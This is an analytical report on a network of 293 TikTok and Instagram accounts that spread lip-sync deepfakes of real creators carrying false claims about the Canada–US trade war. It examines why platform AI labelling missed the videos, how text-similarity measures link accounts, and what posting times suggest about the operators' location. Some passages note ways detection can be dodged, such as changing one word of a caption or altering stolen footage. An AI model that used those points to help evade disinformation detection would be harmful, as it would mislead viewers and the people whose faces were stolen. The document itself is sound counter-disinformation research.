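Deepfakes can be detected even when only a small region is altered. Chen and Xu's detector uses only lip movement, and it separated real from fake quite well on lightly compressed video. So if TikTok has trouble detecting lip-sync deepfakes, that may be because it trained its detector mostly on wholly generated videos, which have signs of AI across the whole frame. This is a guess, since TikTok's training data isn't public. It fits the pattern of labels, but so do the other explanations.

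Another possibility is that the lip-sync deepfakes never had provenance credentials, so nobody needed to strip them. Free lip-sync software that an operator runs at home may not add any. Tom's Guide's *Inside the dark market stealing real identities online* names the free program Wav2Lip among the tools people use to fit new speech to stolen footage. Nobody has published data on the network's original files, so this explanation is also unproven. If the avatars had credentials and the lip-sync deepfakes didn't, that difference would explain the whole gap, even if TikTok's detector had missed every video of both kinds.

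TikTok may also accept a low detection rate to avoid labelling genuine videos as AI. If it checked a million genuine videos of people talking each day and wrongly labelled 1%, it would mislabel 10,000 a day, while the network posted only about a hundred videos a day at its peak. A platform that wants to avoid angering creators would therefore set a high threshold for labelling, and lip-sync deepfakes would be more likely than avatars to fall below it. This too is an inference, because TikTok's threshold and false-alarm rate aren't public.

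Low priority would affect labels on every kind of AI video, so it doesn't explain why TikTok labelled nearly all the avatars and almost none of the altered creators. Platforms may still give labelling low priority. In October 2025, Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta tested platforms with hundreds of synthetic images and videos for Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and found that the platforms often failed to label them. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who co-founded a deepfake detection company, told Indicator that the results suggest AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

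Platforms could also look for stolen footage by using software to compare each upload with videos they already host. A lip-sync deepfake should match its source clip almost everywhere except around the mouth. Fortune (2024) reported that thieves slightly alter stolen images so that automated systems have trouble finding them. Matching would also catch reaction videos and ordinary reposts, so the platform would still have to check whether the words had changed. Matching works only if the platform has the original. Hetherington posted her video on TikTok, while Raven's reel was on Instagram, so Instagram may not have had the original for comparison.

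TikTok's newer tools offer only partial help. The likeness tool TikTok launched in November 2026 lets politicians and accounts with many followers search for AI content that uses their image, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). Its public checker covers only content made with TikTok's own AI tools, according to NetNewsLedger's *TikTok rolls out likeness alerts and an AI-content checker* (2026).

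### Instagram's labels

The 4% and 92% figures apply only to TikTok. Steel and colleagues' summary gives no result for AI labels on the network's Instagram accounts. Instagram's notice that Raven is based in China is about the account's location, not its use of AI.

Other research suggests that Instagram's labels might not have done any better. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, measured misinformation on major platforms in Europe. Only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation it found had a visible label (*SIMODS Report 2*, 2026).

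Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* divides this total into 14% on TikTok, 1.8% on Facebook and 0.9% on YouTube, with no labels seen on Instagram. These figures are probably shares of all the AI-generated misinformation in the study, because they add up to about 16.5%. If they were each platform's own labelling rate, the overall rate couldn't be higher than all of them. TikTok's own rate is therefore probably higher than 14%.

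The zero for Instagram is weak evidence because there may have been few posts for it to label. Only 2.6% of the misinformation posts found there contained AI-generated content, compared with 24% on TikTok. The study also covers many kinds of AI content, so it can't show whether Instagram would detect AI in a video of a real creator whose mouth had been redrawn.

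## Linking 293 accounts through repeated wording and format

Steel and colleagues found the network by tracing the same format, titles, captions and typos from account to account on TikTok and Instagram. The study's summary describes the search in one sentence and doesn't specify how many features an account had to share, how the researchers searched for them or how they checked the results by hand.

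The annex to *Slopaganda*, an earlier study of YouTube channels promoting Alberta's secession, published in April 2026, gives an idea of how such a search works. Bridgman, Ross and Steel worked on both studies. Ross and colleagues started with Canadian Reporter, a channel the Canadian Press had already documented. They searched YouTube for its video titles, found more than 1,000 channels, and compared those channels' titles with the originals. The wording was nearly identical on 35 channels. The researchers reviewed these by hand and dropped 15 that seemed authentic or weren't mainly about secession.

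Without the manual review, that network would have looked 75% larger. Ross and colleagues don't say how many of the 15 were authentic, so readers can't work out how often the title match was wrong.

The search for the Stolen Faces accounts may have started similarly, with the captions of a few reels like Raven's. If the researchers then searched for the captions of each new account they found, one wrongly included account could have led them to include others wrongly, because they would have searched for its captions too.

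### Measuring how similar two captions are

One simple measure is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in the two texts together. It illustrates the idea of text matching, but it isn't known whether Steel and colleagues used it. Take two invented captions:

- Canada just got devastating tarrif news that nobody saw coming
- Canada just got shocking tarrif news that nobody saw coming

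Each has ten words, and nine of them appear in both. Together the captions contain eleven different words, so

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{9}{11} \approx 0.82$$

Jaccard similarity ignores word order, so a shuffled copy of a caption would score 1. Ross and colleagues instead used Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Changing "devastating" to "shocking" takes eight edits. The longer caption has 62 characters, so on the usual scale the similarity is 1 − 8/62, or 0.87. For their chart of shared titles, Ross and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.90, which would have excluded this pair. A strict threshold excludes coincidental matches, but an operator can avoid a match by replacing one long word.

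Neither measure gives extra weight to the misspelling "tarrif". TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) does, because it gives more weight to items that fewer accounts use. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) used it to look for coordinated accounts among 238,000 users who had posted about the 2024 US election.

In a common version, an item's weight is the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that use the item. With 100,000 accounts and base-10 logarithms, a hashtag that 10,000 accounts use has a weight of 1, and one that only ten use has a weight of 4. The comparison multiplies the two accounts' weights for each item they share, so before scaling, the rare hashtag adds 16 times as much to their similarity as the common one.

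### Why a typo counts for more than a topic

The value of a match depends on how often unrelated accounts would match anyway. Suppose 1 in 1,000 accounts posting about Canadian politics belongs to the network. If all of the network's accounts mention tariffs and half of the others do too, an account that mentions tariffs still has only about a 1 in 500 chance of belonging to the network.

Now suppose that half of the network's accounts have used a particular typo, compared with 1 in 10,000 other accounts. Among a million accounts, 500 from the network and about 100 others would then have used the typo, so an account that had used it would have an 83% chance of belonging to the network.

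These numbers are invented, but a popular topic really can attract a huge number of unconnected accounts. *Violences sur TikTok* (2026), from the French research centre CEPREMAP, analyzed nearly a million TikTok videos about protests in autumn 2026 and the accompanying violence, and found no sign of major artificial amplification.

The 83% figure depends heavily on how many people copy captions, because anyone who pastes a caption usually pastes its typos too. If 1 in 100 outside accounts had copied the caption, the million would include about 10,000 outside accounts with the typo, and the chance that an account with the typo belonged to the network would fall to about 5%. A common misspelling such as "tarrif" is also weaker evidence than a strange one, because many people make it independently.

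It is also easy to count the same evidence more than once. Steel and colleagues traced four features, including titles, captions and typos, but one pasted line of text could produce a match on all three of these. Video format is more independent evidence, although people who use the same editing app may get the same subtitles and layout by default.

### Reused scripts

The scripts provide more text to compare than the captions. According to Mon Carnet's summary, the network reused scripts, sometimes with small changes. The invented ultimatum from Trump may be one example, since the researchers report a combined play count for the story. Two people might independently write the same ten-word caption, but they won't independently write the same script for a reel like Raven's, which would be about 500 words long.

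Scripts can also link videos that show different creators. Matching the footage is riskier, because a lip-sync deepfake also matches the creator's own video. A search that relied on footage alone would wrongly count the victims' accounts as part of the network.

Studies of TikTok disagree about how useful transcripts are. Luceri and colleagues found that transcripts matched far too many accounts to help, because so many people had posted the same clips of campaign rallies and news broadcasts. But Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025) found transcripts useful in *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, a study of 24,463 TikTok videos from the two weeks before Germany's 2024 European Parliament election. They found groups of accounts that presented themselves as news outlets, many of which were active only around the election.

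The difference may come partly from the methods. Luceri and colleagues used a language model to compare what the transcripts meant, while Wohlert and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one transcript into another. Comparing exact wording probably works better for the Stolen Faces videos, since many genuine creators make similar points about tariffs. Shared clips should also cause less trouble here, because the operators replaced the original sound.

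The small changes could show how a script spread. If the versions each change the same master text in different ways, their makers probably all had the master. If each version instead keeps the previous one's changes and adds its own, the accounts were more likely copying each other in turn. Someone who copied a script by running a published video through speech recognition might also have introduced transcription errors.

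### Growth by adding accounts

Steel and colleagues report that the network grew from three active accounts posting a combined two videos a day to 157 accounts posting 108. Active accounts averaged 0.67 videos a day at the start and 0.69 at the end, so nearly all of the growth in videos came from adding accounts.

The starting rate is rough, because it comes from only three accounts. One more video a day would have raised it to 1.

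The researchers must have counted an account as active if it posted at any point over several days, since 157 accounts can't all post on a day with only 108 videos. Active accounts averaged 0.7 videos a day, or about five a week.

Over the ninety days, the 293 accounts averaged about 11 videos each. If they posted at the same rate throughout, the average account was active for only about 16 days. Some had probably just started. Others may have stopped posting, since only 157 of the 293 were active at the end. Steel and colleagues describe all 293 as "still active" on 11 November, which presumably means they were still online.

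The growth figures don't show that there was only one operator. An operator might prefer many accounts with few videos each, because losing one would then do little damage. But a supplier who gained customers would produce the same pattern, as would a popular format that more and more people copied.

The researchers' search method could exaggerate the growth. If TikTok or Instagram removed some of the network's accounts in August or September, a later search would have missed them, and the early counts would be too low.

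### How much unconnected accounts match

To judge these matches, researchers need to know how similar uncoordinated accounts are. Ross and colleagues compared their 20 suspicious YouTube channels with six authentic secessionist channels and a talk show that doesn't support secession. The suspicious channels had more repetitive language, and their videos were much more uniform in length and speaking pace.

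Ross and colleagues also studied people who commented on several of the suspicious channels. The most coordinated 1% commented on the same videos roughly a hundred times as often as random groups of equally active accounts. This comparison is strong because it accounts for how often very active commenters end up on the same videos by chance.

Luceri and colleagues had no random comparison of this kind. They gave each account a high score if it resembled many other accounts, especially high-scoring ones, and often kept only the top 2%. There is a top 2% even when nobody is coordinating, so the cut-off alone is weak evidence. The accounts that remained provided better evidence. In August 2024, 68 accounts used identical sequences of hashtags, had usernames starting with the same candidate's name, posted within five minutes of one another and shared videos with the same watermark.

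Wohlert and colleagues set their thresholds for matching transcripts using 20 pairs of videos that two people had labelled by hand. The thresholds classified every pair correctly, but 20 pairs is a small test. A method that gets one pair in ten wrong would still have about a 12% chance of getting all 20 right.

They also found several kinds of false match. Some people used a party's hashtags to criticise it. Supporters of the German right posted videos with the song "L'amour Toujours", which linked their accounts even though the accounts showed no clear signs of automation. The software that compared pictures linked unrelated videos because they had long stretches of black screen.

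The best comparison for the Stolen Faces network would be genuine videos about tariffs that Canadian creators posted in the same weeks. If the researchers ran these through the same search and almost none matched, coincidence would be a very poor explanation for the similarities among the 293 accounts. The study's summary doesn't mention such a test.

Wohlert and colleagues found that repeated matches were more informative than matches close together in time, because common behaviour often coincides by chance. For hashtag sequences and captions, they required ten matches between two accounts. That threshold would keep out someone who had copied a single Stolen Faces caption, but it would also exclude many of the network's own accounts, since the average account had posted only about 11 videos.

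### One owner, one supplier or copycats

Even if the matches are far too close for coincidence, they could still come from a single owner, a common supplier or copying.

Word-for-word copying is common on these platforms. *Des comptes Instagram font réciter à leurs avatars IA érotisés des blagues* (Loupia, 2026) describes AI-generated avatars on Instagram that recite the routines of real comedians, including Salima Passon from Marseille and the American Julia Jasunas. ISPR's *AI deepfake MCs are fooling millions on TikTok with fake news* (2026) describes NPR's reporting on AI personas that copy real TikTok creators' words, including the pauses and "ums". One copy had 200,000 views, while the original had nearly 20 million. A transcript search would match the creator's account with the copycat's, even though different people control them.

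Copycats should be fairly easy to spot if their other videos are available. A copy has to appear after the original, and someone who copied one popular video will probably have many unrelated ones. Copying is a less likely explanation when two accounts repeatedly post the same new script within minutes of each other, because neither has had much time to copy the other.

Even then, the accounts could have a common supplier. *Désinformation et IA* (Malherbe, 2026) describes a start-up that sells accounts, content and fake engagement in a single subscription. 404 Media reported on a hack that revealed the start-up had 1,100 phones and hundreds of AI-generated influencers on TikTok. Such a supplier could control the accounts while different customers paid for the messages, so both the supplier and its customers might be said to run the network.

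People can also make similar videos without buying anything from each other. AI Forensics investigated 383 TikTok accounts of one type, automated accounts that post AI-made content. It attributes the growth of such accounts to the promise of easy money and the appeal of going viral, which could attract many separate operators to the same formats.

Contradictory messages don't help to separate these explanations, because they can come from a single account. One Instagram account made Andrei Jikh say in one reel that Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another that the country was building a future beyond the United States. Luceri and colleagues also found a group that promoted both Republican and Democratic merchandise, with the same person appearing in every video.

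Shared changes over time are better evidence of common control. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied 340 Facebook pages that posted fabricated news and found that their operators created and renamed them in synchronized batches. Someone who sells accounts could also create them in batches, as in the Salva Store case. But separate buyers would have little reason to rename their pages at the same time, so synchronized renaming is stronger evidence of one operator, or of a supplier who still has the passwords.

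A money trail can be even stronger evidence. Downes (2026), in *Vietnamese firm targets Canadians with fake AI news for profit*, quotes a CBC investigation of a company that ran Facebook pages that linked to its own websites, where it showed advertisements. Such links can lead investigators from the pages to a business that profits from them. Steel and colleagues found no visible way for the Stolen Faces network to make money, so they had no such trail to follow.

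The accounts' reaction to a disruption could also help show whether one operator runs them. TikTok said on 13 November that it had taken down accounts associated with the network, according to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026). If all the Instagram accounts then stopped posting within hours, that would suggest a single operator, because separate customers of one supplier would probably react at different times. A switch to a new video format would be weaker evidence, since a supplier could change the format for all its customers.

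TikTok and Meta could probably settle much of this by checking whether the accounts shared devices, phone numbers or internet connections. Even then, a supplier who managed accounts for several customers could look like a single owner.

The repeated wording and format suggest that many of the accounts probably share a source, especially where whole scripts match. The public evidence is much weaker on whether that source is one owner or one supplier.

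### Why 293 could be too low and still include mistakes

The counts are probably too low, partly because the network was still growing when data collection ended on 4 November. At its final rate, it would have posted about 750 more videos by 11 November.

A search based on known wording will also miss accounts that use different wording. If the operators wrote entirely new captions for some accounts, or used another video format, those accounts might share nothing that would lead the researchers to them. Luceri and colleagues similarly found that different signals picked out groups of accounts that only partly overlapped, so any one signal would have missed some of them. They treat their results as a lower bound because they set strict thresholds to avoid accusing genuine users.

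The count of 293 also covers only TikTok and Instagram. If the same operators posted on YouTube or Facebook, those accounts would be extra.

The 293 could still include accounts that don't belong to the network. For example, if 20 of them were copycats and the search had missed 60 real members, the network would have 333 accounts. The published number would then be too low, even though about 7% of the accounts in it were copycats.

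The altered videos of Cole Bennett show how such mistakes could happen. Bennett describes an AI voice and invented words, which sounds very much like this network's work, but Serapio doesn't report any match between the videos and the network's captions or scripts. Someone else could have made them, since lip-sync software and AI voices are available to anyone.

Mistakes in linking accounts would affect some totals more than others. Removing 20 typical accounts would cut the number of videos by about 7%. But plays are concentrated in a few hits, so wrongly including one account with a million plays would inflate the total of 22.1 million by nearly 5%. The researchers could limit this risk by checking the most-watched accounts by hand first.

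## What the videos claimed and which claims were false

Steel and colleagues found that 84% of the network's videos, or roughly 2,700 of 3,201, are about Canada. They also found that videos about the trade war, a category covering tariffs, trade talks, boycotts and the economic fallout, accounted for 71% of plays, or about 15.7 million. According to Serapio, other videos dealt with the Alberta referendum, the elections in Quebec and British Columbia, and the US midterms.

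### Counting videos and counting plays

The 84% is a share of videos, while the 71% is a share of plays. Operators decide how many videos to make about a subject, so the share of videos shows where they put their effort. Plays also depend on what TikTok and Instagram recommend and what people start watching.

A topic's share of videos can be very different from its share of plays. If a network posted 90 videos about hockey that got 1,000 plays each and 10 about tariffs that got 21,000 each, tariffs would make up 10% of the videos and 70% of the plays. Subtracting 71 from 84 therefore doesn't give the percentage of Stolen Faces videos that were about other Canadian subjects. The study's summary doesn't give the trade war's share of videos, so it doesn't show whether trade war videos averaged more or fewer plays than the rest.

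A single popular story can also change a topic's share of plays a lot. The researchers probably counted the invented ultimatum from Trump, which got 5.1 million plays, as a trade war story. If so, the trade war's share of the other 17 million plays was only 62%, and a story that appeared in 5% of the videos raised that share by nine points.

Both shares depend on how the researchers sorted the videos, and it's unclear from the summary whether people or a language model did the sorting. Some of the same researchers used language models for *Slopaganda*, so they may have used one here too.

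The usual way to check a model's sorting is to have a person label some of the same videos and see how often the two agree. But simple agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If two labellers each answered "about Canada" at random 84% of the time, they would still agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of the videos. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

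$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Agreement on 90% of the videos would give a kappa of (0.90 − 0.73) ÷ (1 − 0.73), or about 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Many videos also have more than one subject. In Raven's reel, Ashley Hetherington appears to talk about job losses, US tariffs and the Alberta referendum in 200 seconds. A labeller who can give each video only one topic has to pick one of these, but if several are allowed, the topic shares may add up to more than 100%.

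The "economic fallout" part of the trade war category is especially hard to define. One of the six reels made from Andrei Jikh's clip opens with a warning about a "real estate correction", and labellers might disagree about whether falling house prices count as fallout from the trade war. A generous reading would raise the 71%. The 84% is probably more reliable, because it is usually obvious whether a video is about Canada.

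### One face, several positions

The accounts take both sides of the trade dispute, according to a Canadian Press article about the study in CityNews Toronto. Their narrators present themselves as Canadian in some videos and American in others.

The account @anasxpongofurrov43 posted six Jikh reels. In one, posted on 23 October, he appears to say that "Canada's economy is collapsing even faster than previously thought". The account posted the real estate reel three days later. In another reel, he appears to say that Canada is building a future beyond the United States.

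These messages are compatible, since a country with a collapsing economy would have good reason to look for new trading partners, but they would probably appeal to different people. The first suits viewers who think the government is failing, and the second suits those who are proud of Canada for standing up to Trump. Someone who saw only one of the reels would have no reason to suspect that the account had also posted the other.

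The changes of nationality are harder to explain away, since few people are both Canadian and American. They could also make the scripts more persuasive, because people can seem more credible when they criticise their own side. An operator could have an American narrator complain about US tariffs and a Canadian one complain about Carney's handling of the talks.

The accounts could take both sides without giving them equal time, for example by blaming Trump in 90% of the videos and Carney in 10%. Even if each side had the same number of videos, one could get far more plays. If every version of the ultimatum story presented Carney's response as a show of strength, and the network's other plays were split evenly, the pro-Canadian side would have about 62% of all plays. This is only an illustration, because some versions may have presented his response as reckless.

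It is also unclear how many of the videos favoured Alberta's separation. Raven's reel discusses the referendum, but it appeared six days after the vote, so it can't have influenced the result, though it could have influenced how people saw it.

### The 48-hour ultimatum

The network's most-played story falsely claimed that Trump gave Canada a 48-hour ultimatum and that Carney responded by cancelling $8 billion in US defence contracts. The story appeared in 161 videos on 129 accounts, according to the study, as quoted by CityNews Toronto.

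Those 129 accounts are 44% of the network. There were only 32 more videos than accounts, so at least 97 accounts posted the story exactly once. The story therefore came from much of the network rather than from a few accounts repeating it.

It also drew far more plays per video than the network's other material:

| | Videos | Plays | Average plays per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum story | 161 (5%) | 5.1 million (23%) | about 31,700 |
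| Everything else | 3,040 (95%) | 17.0 million (77%) | about 5,600 |

The average for the ultimatum videos is nearly six times as high, but this doesn't mean most of them did well. If one version had drawn 3 million plays, the other 160 would have averaged only about 13,000.

The age of the videos could also explain part of the gap. The network grew so quickly that roughly a fifth of its videos were no more than a week old when data collection ended, so they had little time to gather plays. If most of the ultimatum videos were older, their age gave them an advantage unrelated to the story. Comparing each video's plays in its first three days would be fairer, but the researchers would need to have recorded the counts repeatedly.

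Popularity may also be the reason there were so many versions. An operator who saw the first few do well would naturally make more.

The story is fairly easy to disprove, because an $8 billion cancellation would be hard to hide. The government would have to tell the contractors, opposition parties would demand an explanation, and any publicly traded contractor would probably have to tell its shareholders. The lack of any such response is strong evidence that the cancellation didn't happen. It would be much weaker evidence against a claim that a small factory had laid off 30 people, because those layoffs might never reach the news.

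### The real events behind the story

The ultimatum story resembles the real breakdown of trade talks in August. In a phone call with CNN, Trump suggested that the United States had added new conditions shortly before the talks' deadline, saying "That sounds like me," according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump says he loves French Canadians as trade war escalates* (2026). US officials had earlier blamed Canada for making new demands and going back on its commitments, while Carney complained of unfair last-minute changes to the American terms.

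Carney did respond defiantly, leaving the talks and announcing dollar-for-dollar retaliation, according to PBS's *Carney warned about economic coercion. Now Trump is testing the Canadian prime minister* (2026). But the retaliation consisted of tariffs on American goods, as Gillies (2026) reported in *Trump telegraphs his weakness on Canada — and Carney doesn’t bite* on the day they began. It was not a cancellation of defence contracts.

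The defence contracts also have a real counterpart. In February 2026, the New Democratic Party proposed that the government cancel a contract for 16 American F-35 fighter jets that it had already committed to buying, according to The Independent's *Mark Carney urged to drop US fighter jet contract despite Trump threats* (2026). The US had warned that it could send its own planes into Canadian airspace if Canada dropped the jets. Canadians had heard about both the proposal and the warning before the network started posting.

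Nobody has shown that whoever wrote the story had these events in mind. If the first version appeared before 21 August, it can't have been based on the collapse of the talks, although it could still have drawn on the dispute over the jets.

The resemblance, deliberate or not, probably made the story more believable. A viewer who vaguely remembered a deadline and an argument about fighter jets might take the story for the latest development. A quick search could turn up genuine articles about both, which a hurried reader might take as confirmation.

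The Observatory had seen this mixture before in the Facebook network that Lavigne and colleagues studied, where false stories typically combined a real topic with an invented quote or statistic, or with a fictional account of events. The network's operators also used one template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties.

### Fabrication, exaggeration and opinion

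The ultimatum is a *fabrication*, because the central event never took place. No choice of wording or context could make it accurate.

The claim that Canada's economy is collapsing exaggerated the real damage from the trade war. The new US tariffs covered about US$20 billion of goods a year, "ranging from hockey sticks to tongue depressors" (Fortune, 2026). Canada's economy produces more than US$2 trillion a year, so losing all of those sales would have directly cut its output by around 1%. A loss of that size would not be a collapse, though it would be painful, especially for the towns that make the goods.

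This calculation leaves out earlier tariffs, cancelled investments and problems in the housing market, so it isn't enough to show how the economy was doing in October. To check the claim properly, a fact-checker would compare the script with the latest figures for output and employment. They would also have to decide what counts as a collapse, which is why exaggerations are harder to rule on than fabrications. The words "even faster than previously thought" add a second claim, that somebody had already measured a collapse and had now revised the estimate, which a fact-checker could ask to see.

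Jikh didn't say the line about building a future beyond the United States. The line itself is mostly opinion, so a fact-checker might find nothing in it to correct. Many Canadians could sincerely agree with it, and it isn't far from mainstream Canadian politics. Carney had drawn international attention by warning that middle powers must resist economic coercion by stronger countries, according to PBS. Viewers who trust Jikh may give the opinion more weight than they would if it came from an anonymous account.

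Even if every script in the network were accurate, the videos would still deceive people about whether the person on screen said the words.

Corrections have to address both the false story and the stolen face. Viewers who see an AI label know that the speaker may not be real, but they may still believe that Trump issued an ultimatum. Fact-checkers can correct the story without mentioning that someone stole the narrator's face.

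Some statements of opinion also contain a factual claim about the speaker. Suppose a script begins, "As a Canadian, I'm ashamed of how Carney handled this." The shame can't be fact-checked, since some Canadians surely feel it. But if the video impersonates an American creator, the claim to be Canadian is false, and the video presents a fake Canadian critic of the Canadian government.

### How many of the videos were false

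Steel and colleagues write that the most-watched videos they checked "contain clear falsehoods". They don't give a falsehood rate in their summary, or specify how many videos they checked, how they chose which claims to test, or what evidence they needed to call one false.

If all 161 versions of the ultimatum story presented it as true, at least 5% of the network's videos contained a fabrication, and those videos accounted for at least 23% of plays. The real figures could be much higher because this counts only one story.

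The most-watched videos are a poor guide to the rest, since false stories may be popular because they are false. An invented showdown between two leaders is more exciting than an accurate summary of tariff rates. Suppose the 100 most-watched videos all contained falsehoods, but only 500 of the other 3,101 did. Checking only the top 100 would give a rate of 100%, while the rate for the whole network would be 19%.

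Lavigne and colleagues examined 5,894 posts from a network of Facebook pages aimed at Canadians and found that 54% were "false or unsupported". The share that was false may be lower, because some unsupported stories may turn out to be true. The 54% also may not apply to the Stolen Faces network, because the Facebook pages existed to send readers to websites full of invented news, while the Stolen Faces videos on TikTok and Instagram mix invented events with general commentary.

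A falsehood rate also depends on whether the researchers count claims or videos. Suppose that 5% of the claims in a set of scripts are false, scattered at random. A short video with two claims would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one falsehood. A longer one with twelve claims, which is plausible for a 200-second reel, would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²). Longer videos would look less accurate even though each claim was just as likely to be true. Counting every error equally would also treat a slightly outdated tariff rate as being as serious as the ultimatum.

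A random sample of the videos would give a fair estimate of how many contain falsehoods. To estimate the share of plays that went to those videos, the researchers could select videos in proportion to their plays, so that one with 100,000 plays would be ten times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000.

The network reused scripts, which would make either job easier. Once a fact-checker has disproved a story, they only need to confirm that the other versions make the same claim, which is much quicker than researching each video from scratch. Starting with the most-watched stories is also sensible if the aim is to correct what people saw. The disproved ultimatum story had 5.1 million plays, about as many as 900 of the network's other videos would have at their average.

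## What posting times and account settings show about location

Steel and colleagues judge that people outside North America "almost certainly" run the network. The study's summary doesn't attach a number to that judgement, but US intelligence analysts use the phrase for probabilities of 95% to 99%. The researchers base the judgement on three observations. The accounts post at hours that don't fit North American time zones, and activity drops during the night in East and Southeast Asia. The accounts' registration times don't fit North America either. Some accounts also have Chinese-language settings or were registered in China.

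The summary attributes these signs to "some accounts" without giving the number of the 293 that showed each one. It identifies only Raven, which Instagram labels as based in China.

The number would mean little without the settings of the other accounts. Twenty Chinese registrations would be a good lead if the other 273 accounts showed no country, but a poor one if 150 of them were registered in Vietnam. Steel and colleagues would presumably have mentioned a second country if one had stood out.

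### How a daily lull points to a time zone

Accounts run by hand usually go quiet while their operators sleep. To find the quiet hours, a researcher can convert every posting time to UTC (the world's reference clock), count the posts in each hour of the day and look for the stretch with the fewest. The researcher can then work out where it was night during those hours.

Suppose the emptiest stretch ran from 17:00 to 23:00 UTC. These hours are invented, since the summary doesn't give the real ones.

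| Place | Local time of the lull |
|---|---|
| Tokyo, Seoul | 02:00 to 08:00 |
| Beijing, Taipei, Singapore, Manila | 01:00 to 07:00 |
| Hanoi, Bangkok | 00:00 to 06:00 |
| Dhaka | 23:00 to 05:00 |
| Delhi | 22:30 to 04:30 |
| Toronto (summer) | 13:00 to 19:00 |
| Vancouver (summer) | 10:00 to 16:00 |

If someone in Toronto didn't post in the afternoon because they were at work, there should be a second gap at roughly 05:00 to 11:00 UTC, when they would be asleep, and the afternoon gap should shrink at weekends.

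A daily lull in posting can't distinguish Beijing from Manila, because the two cities have the same local time. It can barely distinguish Beijing from Hanoi, which is one hour behind, because people's bedtimes vary by more than an hour.

Serapio's article for CTV places the network "possibly in east or south Asia", whereas Steel and colleagues refer to East and Southeast Asia. South Asia includes India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, while Southeast Asia includes Vietnam and the Philippines. CTV's wording may be a slip, but a lull in posting might not rule out South Asia. The lull in the example would run from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. in Dhaka, Bangladesh, during normal sleeping hours.

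Most of the network's accounts posted too little for this method to work on them individually. They averaged about 11 videos each, and 11 videos posted at random times, plotted on a single 24-hour clock, have a 57% chance of leaving a gap of at least six hours. Researchers therefore have to combine many accounts, so the result depends on those accounts belonging together. The combined result would also mostly reflect the network's last few weeks, when it was posting far more than in August.

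Holidays could help distinguish between countries that share a time zone. Most offices in mainland China close for National Day in the first week of October, while those in Singapore and Manila stay open. A sharp drop in posting that week would point to China more clearly than any nightly pause.

Clock changes provide another test. Most of Canada and the United States put their clocks back on 1 November, so a daily routine in Toronto would have moved by an hour in UTC. A routine in China or Vietnam wouldn't have moved, because neither country changes its clocks. The researchers stopped collecting data three days later, so there is little data from after the change to compare. The summary doesn't mention either test.

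### Office hours in a network aimed at Taiwan

*Chinese Network Launches Hundreds of Fake Dating Accounts* (Lin, 2026) describes 294 accounts on Threads, Meta's text-based platform, that posed as women in Taiwan looking for husbands. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false information online, found the accounts, and Chia-Tzu Ho, a Taiwanese researcher, analyzed 457 of the network's posts from four days. The accounts posted mainly between 9 a.m. and 7 p.m. Beijing time, with a break from noon to 1 p.m.

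An hour-long midday pause shared across accounts suggests paid staff taking lunch, whereas a nightly pause could come from one person posting at home. The midday pause also helps identify the time zone, because its start and end are clearer than those of a night's sleep. But noon in Beijing is 11 a.m. in Hanoi, so an early lunch in Hanoi would produce the same pattern.

Taipei and Beijing are in the same time zone, so the posting hours can't show that the accounts were outside Taiwan. Lin had to rely on other evidence for that. Most accounts hid their location. Of those that displayed one, most were in China and a few were in Pakistan, India or Bangladesh.

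NewsGuard also found 90 cases of several accounts posting similar content at once, which suggests automation. Automated posting wouldn't need to pause for lunch, so staff were probably there to start each batch. But posting in batches means that the 457 posts reflect far fewer separate decisions about when to post. Four days are too few to show whether the accounts regularly went quiet at weekends.

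The Stolen Faces summary does not mention a drop in posting at lunchtime or on weekends. Either pattern would strengthen the case that the network is run from an office, and the researchers could check for both in the posting times they already have.

The two networks have a small similarity in their account names. NewsGuard found that 118 of the Threads accounts fit a naming pattern it associates with an earlier pro-China network, typically an animal followed by a six- to eight-digit number, such as @giraffe.6804250. Raven's handle, @jellyfish.3589427, also fits. One handle is very weak evidence of a connection, particularly if an account seller or sign-up tool generates names like this for unrelated customers. The account that posted the six Andrei Jikh reels, @anasxpongofurrov43, doesn't fit the pattern. Checking the other 34 Instagram accounts would be easy.

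### How platforms determine an account's country

TikTok's *Codebook*, a guide to the data it offers researchers, defines an account's region code as the country where its creator registered it. By that definition, the code should stay the same if the owner moves abroad or sells the account.

TikTok's help pages mention using the region of a phone's SIM card and the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, to determine an account's country, according to the security website PCrisk. An archived TikTok privacy policy on ConductAtlas also lists the device's system settings as a source for a user's approximate location. In the United States, TikTok's policy now allows it to collect a precise location if the user agrees, Fortune (2026) reported, but someone pretending to be in another country is unlikely to agree.

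The Codebook lists a creation time for each video but not for each account, so it doesn't explain how Steel and colleagues obtained the registration times. They may have used TikTok's ID numbers. Dividing the ID of Hetherington's original video, 7652448656527772959, by 2³² gives about 1,781,724,546. Read as seconds since the start of 1970, that is 19:29 UTC on 17 June 2026, the day she posted it. If account IDs work the same way, they would give each registration time to the second.

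Instagram determines an account's country from its stated location, devices and connection information. It shows the country on posts only for certain accounts based outside the place where most of their audience is. A separate profile label, "Account based in", also appears only for certain accounts, according to an Instagram help page. An account with neither label could therefore be based anywhere, including China.

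TikTok is unavailable in mainland China, according to VOA, and most people there use its sister app Douyin instead. China also blocks Instagram. An operator on the mainland would usually need a VPN to use either app. A VPN routes internet traffic through another place and gives the user an IP address there. VOA describes pro-China TikTok accounts that appeared to be run from Singapore, but an operator in China using a Singaporean VPN might look the same.

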